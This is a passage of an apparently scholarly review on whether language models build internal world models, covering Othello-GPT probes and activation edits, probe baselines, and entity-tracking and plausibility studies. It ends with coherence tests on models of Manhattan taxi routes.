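After the moves "C5 C6", the disc on D5 has changed colour twice, although D5 does not appear in the transcript. Black can now play at C7, D6, E3 or F4, and understanding why D6 is legal requires knowing that the disc on D5 is white.

### When a hidden state counts as a representation

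*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an Othello player who hears an unseen listener calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. The player then finds a grid made of two sorts of seeds, laid out exactly like the discs on the board. The grid is good evidence that the listener keeps track of the board. To find out whether the listener also bases its calls on the grid, the player would have to move a seed and listen to what it calls next.

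Reading the board from a network's activations with a probe is like finding the grid of seeds, and editing those activations is like moving a seed. But unlike someone looking at the seeds, a probe may compute the board from other information in the activations, even if the network never did.

How likely this is depends on the kind of probe. A *linear probe* for one tile computes

$$p(x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wx),$$

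where *x* is the hidden state, which in Othello-GPT is a list of 512 numbers, and *W* is a table of weights with three rows. Multiplying them gives three scores, one each for black, white and empty, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each score is only a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. A *two-layer probe* adds a step:

$$p(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big).$$

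Here $W_2$ produces weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ combines the results. The extra step lets the probe compute conditions such as "one or the other, but not both", which no weighted sum can express. The probe can therefore detect more complicated encodings of the board, but it can also compute more of the board state itself instead of reading it from the model's activations.

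Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this danger. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

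| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe scored 97.3% on the real task, compared with 97.2% for the linear probe, but it also memorised almost all of the random tags. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

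Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs a baseline but objected to the control task, which gives each word one random label. In that task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The ideal solver for such a task only memorises labels, so it looks nothing like a solver for real grammar. The objection matters for Othello because the main worry there is that the probe itself applies the rules of the game, and random labels do not test for that.

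A control works best when it targets the specific shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the advantage of early states but removes any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels still did better. Studies of program states, described below, use altered program semantics for a similar purpose.

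### Legal moves without the rules

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable tiles its own token. The four centre tiles need none because nobody can play there. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and its weights started at random, so nothing marked C5 as a neighbour of C6. The researchers trained one copy on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. Neither copy received the rules or any indication that a board existed.

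Next-token prediction on random games rewards a network for predicting which moves are legal. After "C5 C6", the best prediction gives each of the four legal moves (C7, D6, E3 and F4) a probability of 0.25, for an average penalty of 1.39. Spreading the probability evenly over those four and one illegal move raises the average penalty to 1.61. The penalty does not depend on how the network works out which moves are legal.

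Li and colleagues checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal in games outside the training set. The copy trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorization cannot explain the first figure. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games, none of which opened at C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the new copy's error rate was only 0.02%. Some test positions could also have arisen in training, since different orders of play can lead to the same board, but the network receives only moves, so it could not have recalled a game beginning with C5. It could still have learned many shorter regularities that apply across openings, and later work on the network's many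 local rules examines that possibility.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues next trained 64 probes on each layer, one for every tile. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The lowest error rates across the eight layers were:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

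The linear probe's error never fell below 20%, and it was only slightly lower on a trained network than on an untrained one. The two-layer probe did much better on the trained networks. On the network trained on random games, this probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board, but not in a simple linear form.

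The untrained network is a check on the probe. Its random weights scramble the moves but preserve some information about them. If a two-layer probe could easily work out the board from such a scrambled record, it should have done well here too, but its error stayed around 26%. The check is useful but not conclusive, because training might have arranged the record of moves more conveniently and left the probe to work out the colours. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, raises the same worry about these probes.

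### Editing the board

To find out whether the predictions depend on the encoding, Li and colleagues changed it. Suppose the probe reads D5 as white and they want it to read black. Call the altered board *B′*. They compute the penalty $\mathcal{L}$ that the probe incurs if *B′* is the right answer, and then work out how a small change in each number of the hidden state would affect that penalty. They move the hidden state a short way in the direction that reduces it, and repeat:

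$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where *α* sets the size of the step. Training a network uses the same procedure to adjust its weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the hidden state changes.

Li and colleagues edited the hidden state for the latest move at layer 4 and again at every later layer. A single edit is not enough, because later layers bring in information from earlier positions in the transcript, where the hidden states still represent the old board. In one case they show, the layer after the edit turned the tile back to its original colour.

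With D5 turned black, the legal moves would change from C7, D6, E3 and F4 to B7, C7, E3, F3 and F4. D6 drops out because it no longer traps anything. B7 and F3 become legal because D5 now supplies the black disc at the far end of a diagonal. No legal game leads to this board, since White's move at C6 has to turn D5 white. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits to boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 to boards like this one that it cannot. If the new board allowed *N* moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal ones among them, plus the legal ones missing. The average number of errors was:

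| Edited board | Predictions without the edit | Predictions after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

This is good evidence that the model uses a board state to predict moves. It also makes it less likely that the hidden state holds only a list of moves, from which the probe computes the board. No legal list of moves leads to an unreachable board, so the edit couldn't have worked by replacing one such list with another. And if the edit had changed only the probe's output, we wouldn't expect the model's predictions to match the legal moves on the new board.

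Editing one tile may also disturb others, and adding a penalty for this did not clearly help. Success also depends on the layer where the edit starts. Early layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and after an edit near the last layer, too little computation remains to change the network's predicted moves.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which tiles each prediction depends on. They edited one tile at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the copy trained on random games, almost all the tiles that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many other tiles mattered too. That makes sense, because experts choose among legal moves in order to win, while the moves in random games follow no strategy that a model could learn.

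### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probe had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe on the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. The linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% that a two-layer probe reached with the old labels.

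A change of labels can matter so much because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. For an occupied tile, let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black if *mt* = 1 and white if *mt* = −1. A linear probe would need a weighted sum *am* + *bt* + *k* that is positive for black and negative for white. The sum would have to be positive when *m* and *t* are both 1 and when both are −1, and adding those two cases gives 2*k* > 0. It would also have to be negative when *m* and *t* differ, and adding those two cases gives 2*k* < 0. No values of *a*, *b* and *k* satisfy both conditions. A two-layer probe can compute the product *mt*, which is why it succeeded with black and white.

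The network's encoding of the board suits its task better than the researchers' first choice did. A move is legal if it traps "your" discs between "my" discs, whichever player is moving, so the same rules work for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the move sequence, attend only to every other move. Some of these attend to the current player's moves and others to the opponent's.

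The new labels allow a much simpler activation edit. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the hidden state at each layer, with no repeated search. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction instead erased a disc, and reduced average errors from 2.73 to 0.02. A linear probe can compute very little by itself, so these results mostly answer the objection that the probe was playing the game.

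The Othello results also show that a failed probe is evidence only about the label, the type of probe and the layer that the researchers tried. The linear probe for black and white failed because a square's colour depends on a combination of two facts that the network records separately. Anyone who had run only that probe would have concluded that the network had no good record of the board. The same thing could easily happen with code. A network might record whether a setting is at its default value and, separately, whether the default is on or off. A linear probe for "the setting is on" would then fail for the same algebraic reason.

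Nanda and colleagues call the underlying danger "projecting our preconceptions". They add that whether a representation is linear can depend on what one takes the feature to be. If a network that calculates gravity stores the square of the distance between two objects, it represents the squared distance linearly but the distance itself nonlinearly.

### Is the board the whole explanation?

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. This sometimes happens from about move 30 and becomes more common as the game goes on. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the board should become readable at an earlier layer than the moves. The probes' accuracy also drops towards the end of the game.

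A possible reason is that late in the game most empty tiles are legal moves, so simpler cues are often enough. The encoded board still matters at this stage, because edits made after move 30 reduced the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, one of which uses the board. The network still counts as using the encoded board, since that requires only that its output depend on the encoding, but the encoded board does not explain every prediction.

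One can also ask how much of a probe's score requires a board at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on simple facts about the transcript, without using the network. The richest set recorded whether anyone had played on a tile, which player had, and how long ago. This amounts to a board on which nobody ever turns a disc over. It was enough to classify about 80% of tiles correctly. Garg treats such a score as a floor and asks what share of the distance from there to a perfect score a probe covers:

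$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

In Garg's rerun, the linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which is below the floor, so it is no evidence that the network tracks which discs have turned over. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6%, which covers 92% of the distance from the floor to 100%. Garg's two-layer probe for black and white scored 89.2%, or 45% of the distance, but it had far less training data than the original. The 98.3% that Li and colleagues reported would cover about nine-tenths. These shares are approximate, because the floor would be higher if it included rough guesses about which discs had turned over. Even so, an accuracy of 75% or 80% may involve no tracking of captures, although it sounds impressive for a network that never received a board.

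### Other networks and other methods

Hazineh and colleagues repeated the linear result in networks of different sizes. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), they found a linear representation of the board even in a network with one layer and one attention head, and a stronger one in deeper networks. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato note similar findings in networks trained on chess. In their own study, they vary the rules of Othello so that the same sequence of moves leads to different boards under different rules.

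Further work on the original network has shown how it organises the board. The usual linear probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three labels on each of the 64 tiles. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has one code for each tile and one for each label, and reads the board from how the hidden state combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many weights, and its tile codes reflected the board's rows and columns. The separately trained linear directions could also be derived from the tile and label codes. Edits to several tiles at once left almost no errors, but Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for each test case, and a single fixed strength might work less well.

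The 0.01% counts only the network's most probable move, which can be legal even when illegal moves get some of the probability. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Their linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, which is unsurprising in a network trained to predict legal moves. The probes could also distinguish moves onto occupied tiles, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. This is more interesting, because next-token prediction penalises probability on all three alike. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses these distinctions.

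Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that did not come from probes. They object that a probe can pick up accidental correlations, and that probing each tile separately misses spatial relations because it does not reveal how the network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven models (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5) on the two sets of games. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of the results were wrong even after training on all the random games.

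Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' hidden states in pairs, with a method from machine translation. They fed two models the same games and looked for a linear map that would turn one model's hidden states into the other's. In one version, the method knows which hidden states belong to the same point in the same game. In the other, it has to find the map without being told. After mapping, they measured how closely the hidden states pointed in the same direction. The similarities ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%. (The abstract claims up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but none of the similarity scores is that high.)

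This method doesn't require researchers to choose between labels such as "black" and "mine", so it avoids the mistake made with the first linear probes. It also extends the evidence on legal moves to larger networks and different designs. But it is weaker evidence about the board than Yuan and Søgaard suggest, because it maps one network's hidden states to another's rather than to the board. Both networks received the same moves, so their hidden states might match because both record the latest move or the stage of the game. A comparison between untrained networks would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared input, but Yuan and Søgaard don't report one. They also report no activation edits or direct reading of the tiles.

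The six models compared had each trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves in 27% to 38% of cases on the random games. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between Bart and Mistral, which chose illegal moves 31.7% and 34.4% of the time. Two networks can evidently have very similar hidden states while neither has learned to play legally, so high similarity does not show that either represents the colour of D5 correctly.

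## World states inside models trained on ordinary text

Othello-GPT was trained on text about a single board, and whether a move was legal always depended on that board. Ordinary writing covers far more, and a model can often predict the next word without keeping track of any situation at all. We therefore can't infer from the Othello results what a network learns from novels, news and web pages. To find out, researchers have probed models trained on such text for lasting facts, such as where a city lies, and for the temporary situations a passage describes.

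### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed Llama-2 the names of about 40,000 places and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the end of its name. They did the same for dates, including the years historical figures died. In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 84% of the variation in years of death. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the figure was only 36%.

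The network might record only which country a place is in. The probe is trained on thousands of coordinates, so it could learn where each country lies and supply the positions itself. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark retrained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each target place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position was. Random guessing would give an error of 50%. The error was 7% in the ordinary test and 16% for places in the omitted countries. The probe got an omitted country's relative position roughly right but not its actual position. They call this weak evidence that the network records coordinates, and concede that it might record a hierarchy of regions instead.

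Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether models use the information they encode about location and date. They looked for single neurons whose activity follows either one, and report that basic edits to those neurons' activations give strong evidence that the models do use it.

The standing objection, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also raise, is that word counts already contain a rough map of the world. Louwerse and Zwaan make this point in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*. A probe given only these counts would provide a baseline for the network's score, as Garg's facts about the transcript did for Othello. The objection is a good one against the claim that the network has worked out more geography than its training text contains, but it doesn't count against the idea that text can teach geography, since it depends on the text containing geography. Gurnee and Tegmark claim only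 to have found "basic ingredients of a world model".

### Objects in a story

To know what a beaker holds in a new story, a model needs more than word counts from old text. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether models track such states. They took BART and T5, which were pretrained on large collections of ordinary English, and trained them further on short texts from two small worlds. In Alchemy, a passage lists the coloured liquid in each beaker and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms and handles objects. If a chest holds only a key, the chest is empty after "You pick up the key", although that sentence doesn't mention the chest.

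A linear probe predicted the resulting situation from the hidden states at the words for each object. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it predicted every fact correctly.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: all beakers | TextWorld: one object or pair | TextWorld: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, both stages of training | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
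| T5, ordinary text only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network trained on small-world text only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Assuming that nothing changed is right 62.7% of the time for single beakers, so those scores are less impressive than they look. The scores for whole situations in TextWorld are more informative. T5 trained only on ordinary text scored 38.9%, while a network trained only on the small-world text scored 14.4%, so much of the ability seems to have come from ordinary text. Even at the best score, nearly half the situations were partly wrong, in tasks that most people would find very simple.

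Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the models' activations. They wrote two passages that began with the same beakers, one ending with beaker 1 being emptied and the other with beaker 2 being emptied. They then replaced the hidden states for beaker 2 in the first passage with those from the second. Neither passage had produced this combination, which should represent two empty beakers. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% before the edit. For BART the figure rose from 20.4% to 57.7%. This is evidence that the models use the represented state when generating text, although both had received further training on Alchemy.

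BART and T5 process a whole passage in both directions before they generate anything. A later sentence can therefore change the hidden states at a beaker's first mention, which are the states the Alchemy probe used. Most language models today work only from left to right, so their hidden states for "the jar is in Box 2" stay the same when a later sentence removes the jar. These models need another way to track the jar.

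Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for world states in left-to-right models, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their passages describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with words such as "Box 1 contains the". At that point, they used one set of probes to predict the location of every object in the passage. In CodeLlama, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named at the end, and was right almost 90% of the time, against about 50% by chance.

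CodeLlama apparently gathers the relevant information when the last sentence names a box, rather than keeping a running record of all seven boxes. As with Othello, a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a record is absent, but probes at several other words did no better. A full record was more useful for Othello-GPT's task, since any part of the board could affect which moves were legal.

Tang and colleagues then examined how the models handle removal. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the hidden state at "jar" contains a signal that makes the model less likely to name the jar later, whichever box the question is about. The original test couldn't reveal this shortcut because each object was in only one box. When the researchers erased the signal at "jar", the model named the jar again. A probe could read at "Box 2" which object had left which box, but erasing the corresponding signal there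 had no effect on the model's answers about the removed object, so this edit gave no evidence that the model uses this information.

If removal works this way, the models should fail on passages where an object is removed from one box but is still in another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 passages for each of three such cases. The table shows how often the models wrongly suppressed the object, and how many of those errors the best single-layer edit fixed.

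| Passage | CodeLlama-13B: errors | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: errors | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Removes a pill from one box while another box also holds a pill | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

These edits are convincing because the researchers used what they had found inside the models to predict errors that the existing test had missed, and then repaired many of them. The edits support the claim that the models use an internal state, but they count against a coherent world model because the models update that state incorrectly when something is removed. The larger model almost always handled the returned peach correctly, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a handful of errors. Both models date from before 2025 and had to complete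 the sentence immediately. Writing out the contents after each step generally helps models with such problems.

### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

Following a story also requires some idea of what could happen next. Someone might cool a drink with ice or, less commonly, with snow. Cooling it with fire is impossible, and cooling it with yesterday makes no sense. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' hidden states distinguish common, less common, impossible and nonsensical events. They used models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 13 billion weights.

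They took pairs of sentences that differed in category but in little else, and subtracted the hidden state at one sentence's final full stop from that at the other's. The average over *n* pairs gives a direction:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k^{+} - r_k^{-}\right).$$

Here $r_k^{+}$ might come from an improbable sentence and $r_k^{-}$ from an impossible one. To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each hidden state by $\bar v$, number by number, and added up the results. They labelled the sentence with the larger sum as improbable. In models with at least 2 billion weights, this worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities of the whole sentences. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy even in distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones, where guessing would give 50%.

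The researchers derived the directions from violations of physics and from nonsense such as baking a cake inside a sigh, but the directions also worked on other kinds of sentence. These included biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings, and sentences in which a laptop buys a teacher. "The laptop bought the teacher" has the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop", so counts of which words occur together can't distinguish them. More detailed statistics, such as which nouns usually do the buying, still could. Another test compared research funded by a microscope with research funded by a traveller. The microscope sentences tended to have the higher probability because microscopes have more to do with research, but the directions reliably identified them as the nonsensical ones.

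Sentence probabilities do contain some of this information. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found in *Shades of Zero* that these probabilities separate the four categories overall, but that they separate improbable from impossible events later in training than the other neighbouring pairs. This distinction also appears last in hidden states, as Lepori and colleagues found, and younger children find it hard too.

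People often disagree about what is possible. In one set of answers, everyone thought a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% thought so for five days and 5% for five years. A simple statistical model predicted 94%, 67% and 25% from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. The same method applied to sentence probabilities gave 59%, 63% and 60%, which barely distinguishes the cases. The hidden states contain information about where people will disagree, but the statistical model had to be fitted to people's answers to other sentences to turn that information into percentages. Strictly, then, the statistical model assigned the percentages, although Lepori says in Brown University's announcement that the language models also assigned roughly 50% where people split evenly.

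These results support the claim that the models encode how plausible an event is. The evidence that they use this information is preliminary. Lepori and colleagues added multiples of the directions to the hidden states of two small models while the models completed sentences. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", adding the direction for impossible events led Gemma-2-2B to suggest a telescope or a microscope. But with the direction for nonsense added, Llama-3.2-3B still suggested hitting a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club, all of which are possible. On average, the unedited models assigned lower probability to the text generated with these edits as the intended category moved from improbable to impossible to nonsensical.

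Lepori describes the results as evidence that models encode "something like the causal constraints of the real world". This claim is stronger than the experiments support. A model can mark cooling a drink with fire as impossible without predicting that the fire would heat the drink, which a causal model would have to do. It is also unclear what the direction between improbable and impossible measures, because it correlates with people's ratings of how likely an event is, but also with how easily they can picture it and how grammatical the sentence is.

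### Predicting what happens next

Text environments, in which a player types an action and a program replies with the result, test prediction directly. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict the program's replies. The environments were a simulated household (ALFWorld), a laboratory (SciWorld), an adventure game (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a set of software tools (StableToolBench). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly and correctly indicated whether the task was complete. Without further training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of seven models in most of the tests. The table compares it with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B after training on records of actions and replies.

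| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Some of the difference comes from wording. A model might know that the fridge is now open without knowing which sentence the program uses to report it. GPT-5 matched only 13.1% of SciWorld's replies without examples, well below the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, but reached 49.4% with three examples. It is very unlikely to have learned much about laboratories from so few. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the models also received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards.

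To test long action sequences, the researchers had other language models carry out whole tasks inside the trained model's simulation. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment and divided the success rate by the players' success rate when working there directly. The ratio for Qwen averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld. This is a loose measure, because a plan can succeed even if the simulation got some states wrong. The ratio can also be high when players rarely succeed, as with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 1.00 in ALFWorld with a success rate of 7.7% in both cases.

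In WebShop the ratio fell to 0.67, mainly because the model couldn't simulate the search results. The site's rules don't determine those results, which depend on what the shop stocks, just as the outcome of `fetch` depends on the server. With GPT-4o as the player, starting the simulation with real search results raised the ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The training records came from games played by GPT-4o, and the simulation was less reliable for players that behaved differently. In a smaller SciWorld test, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when all the records came from GPT-4o and 0.81 when the same number of records came from four models.

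Success after such training shows what such a network can learn from records of actions and their results. It doesn't show that Qwen had learned how these environments work from ordinary text, because the training included tens of thousands of examples of their rules in operation. Othello-GPT learned its board from game records, without any ordinary text. The trained models also did well in ALFWorld rooms with new layouts, so they hadn't merely memorised floor plans, but the rules for opening a fridge were the same as in training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes between the implicit knowledge that models may gain from general text and the improvement that comes from explicit training on interactions.

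Claude's scores without that training are better evidence of what a model already knows before it encounters a new environment, but Claude's developers didn't train it on ordinary text alone. A cleaner test would repeat the comparison that Li, Nye and Andreas made with T5, by training a copy of Qwen with random starting weights on the same records. If that copy did just as well, ordinary text would have contributed little to the final score.

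## Whether correct predictions show a correct model

After enough training, Qwen predicted almost every reply of a simulated household word for word. This accuracy doesn't directly show that a model is coherent, meaning that it treats equivalent situations alike and distinguishes different ones. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for both properties in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and found networks that predicted almost perfectly but failed the tests.

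### Worlds with a fixed list of states

The tests apply to worlds that work like a *finite automaton*. Such a world has a limited number of states, and the current state and the next token determine the next state. One example is a town with one street and three corners, numbered from west to east. A car starts at corner 1, and each token, E or W, moves it one corner east or west.

| Car is at | After E | After W |
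|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Impossible |
| Corner 2 | Corner 3 | Corner 1 |
| Corner 3 | Impossible | Corner 2 |

A route is valid if it contains no impossible move. The routes "E" and "E E W" both end at corner 2, so the same moves are possible after either.

For a state *q* of the world *W*, let $L^W(q)$ be the set of all valid continuations from that state. For a sequence *s*, let $L^m(s)$ be the set of all continuations that the model *m* could produce after it, meaning those with a probability above zero. Vafa and colleagues define *recovery* of the world as

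$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

for every state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to it. In the town, a model that has recovered the world allows "E W" after both "E" and "E E W", and doesn't allow "E E" after either. Real networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the researchers counted a token as allowed if its probability was above a threshold, usually 1%.

They proved that a model recovers the world if and only if, after every valid sequence, it allows exactly the valid next tokens. A long route is valid only if each move is possible when the car reaches it, so a model that is right about every single move after every possible history is also right about longer routes. Conversely, a single move is a very short route, so a model that is right about all routes is right about single moves.

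This might seem to justify judging a model by its next-token predictions, but the proof requires those predictions to be perfect. To show how little near-perfection guarantees, Vafa and colleagues describe a stacking game based on Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a column is a legal choice until it fills up. Now take a model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. In a grid with 1,000 rows, a column can have 1,001 different heights, and only one of them means that it is full. The share of possible boards with no full column is therefore

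$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

On all those boards, the model allows exactly the right moves. It predicts the next token correctly in over 99% of states but contains no information about the board.

### Telling states apart

A next-token test can't reliably tell boards in the stacking game apart, because different boards can allow the same next move. Longer sequences of moves can. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that for any two states in an automaton without duplicate states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. If the town had five corners, both E and W would be possible from corners 2, 3 and 4, so the next move alone would not distinguish them. But "W W" would be possible from corner 3 and impossible from corner 2. The sequence needed may be long. In the stacking game, distinguishing an empty board from one with a single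 disc takes 1,000 moves, all in that disc's column.

Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from the theorem. In the *compression* test, they choose one state and two sequences that lead to it. The same continuations are valid after both sequences, so the model fails if it allows a continuation after one but not the other.

In the *distinction* test, they choose two different states, *q₁* and *q₂*, and a sequence leading to each, *s₁* and *s₂*. Let *B* be the set of shortest sequences that are possible from *q₁* but not from *q₂*, and let *D* be the set of continuations that the model allows after *s₁* but not after *s₂*. The model's recall is the share of real differences that it reproduces:

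$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D|}{|B|}.$$

Precision is the share of the model's own shortest differences that are real. The model that ignores the stacking board treats every pair of boards alike, so *D* is empty and the model's recall is zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running from one intersection to the next in one direction. Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training text gave the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions and an end-of-trip marker. The text contained no map. A state is the current intersection plus the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

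The researchers trained networks from scratch on three kinds of route: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after adding random traffic delays, and random walks through the city. The linear probe in the table reads the current intersection from the networks' hidden states.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
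| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks seemed to navigate very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest available. The probe results also support the claim that the networks encode a state. But the networks often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. The random-walk network passed every compression test when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, but its score fell to 0.50 when they compared whole continuations.

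A compression score of 0.50 can result from rare errors, so it does not mean that the network confuses half the intersections in Manhattan. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of routes, and the pair failed if the network allowed even one turn after one route but not after the other. If continuations averaged 40 turns and mismatches were independent, one mismatch in about 1,700 turns would lower the score to 0.50.

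The scores also depend on the threshold for counting a turn as allowed. These are the results for the random-walk network in a separate set of trials:

| Lowest probability that counts as allowed | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. That is true if coherence means a perfect score, but at a threshold of 0.01% the random-walk network does fairly well on both tests. The other two networks don't do well at any threshold, because their distinction recall never rises above 0.34.

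### A map with impossible streets

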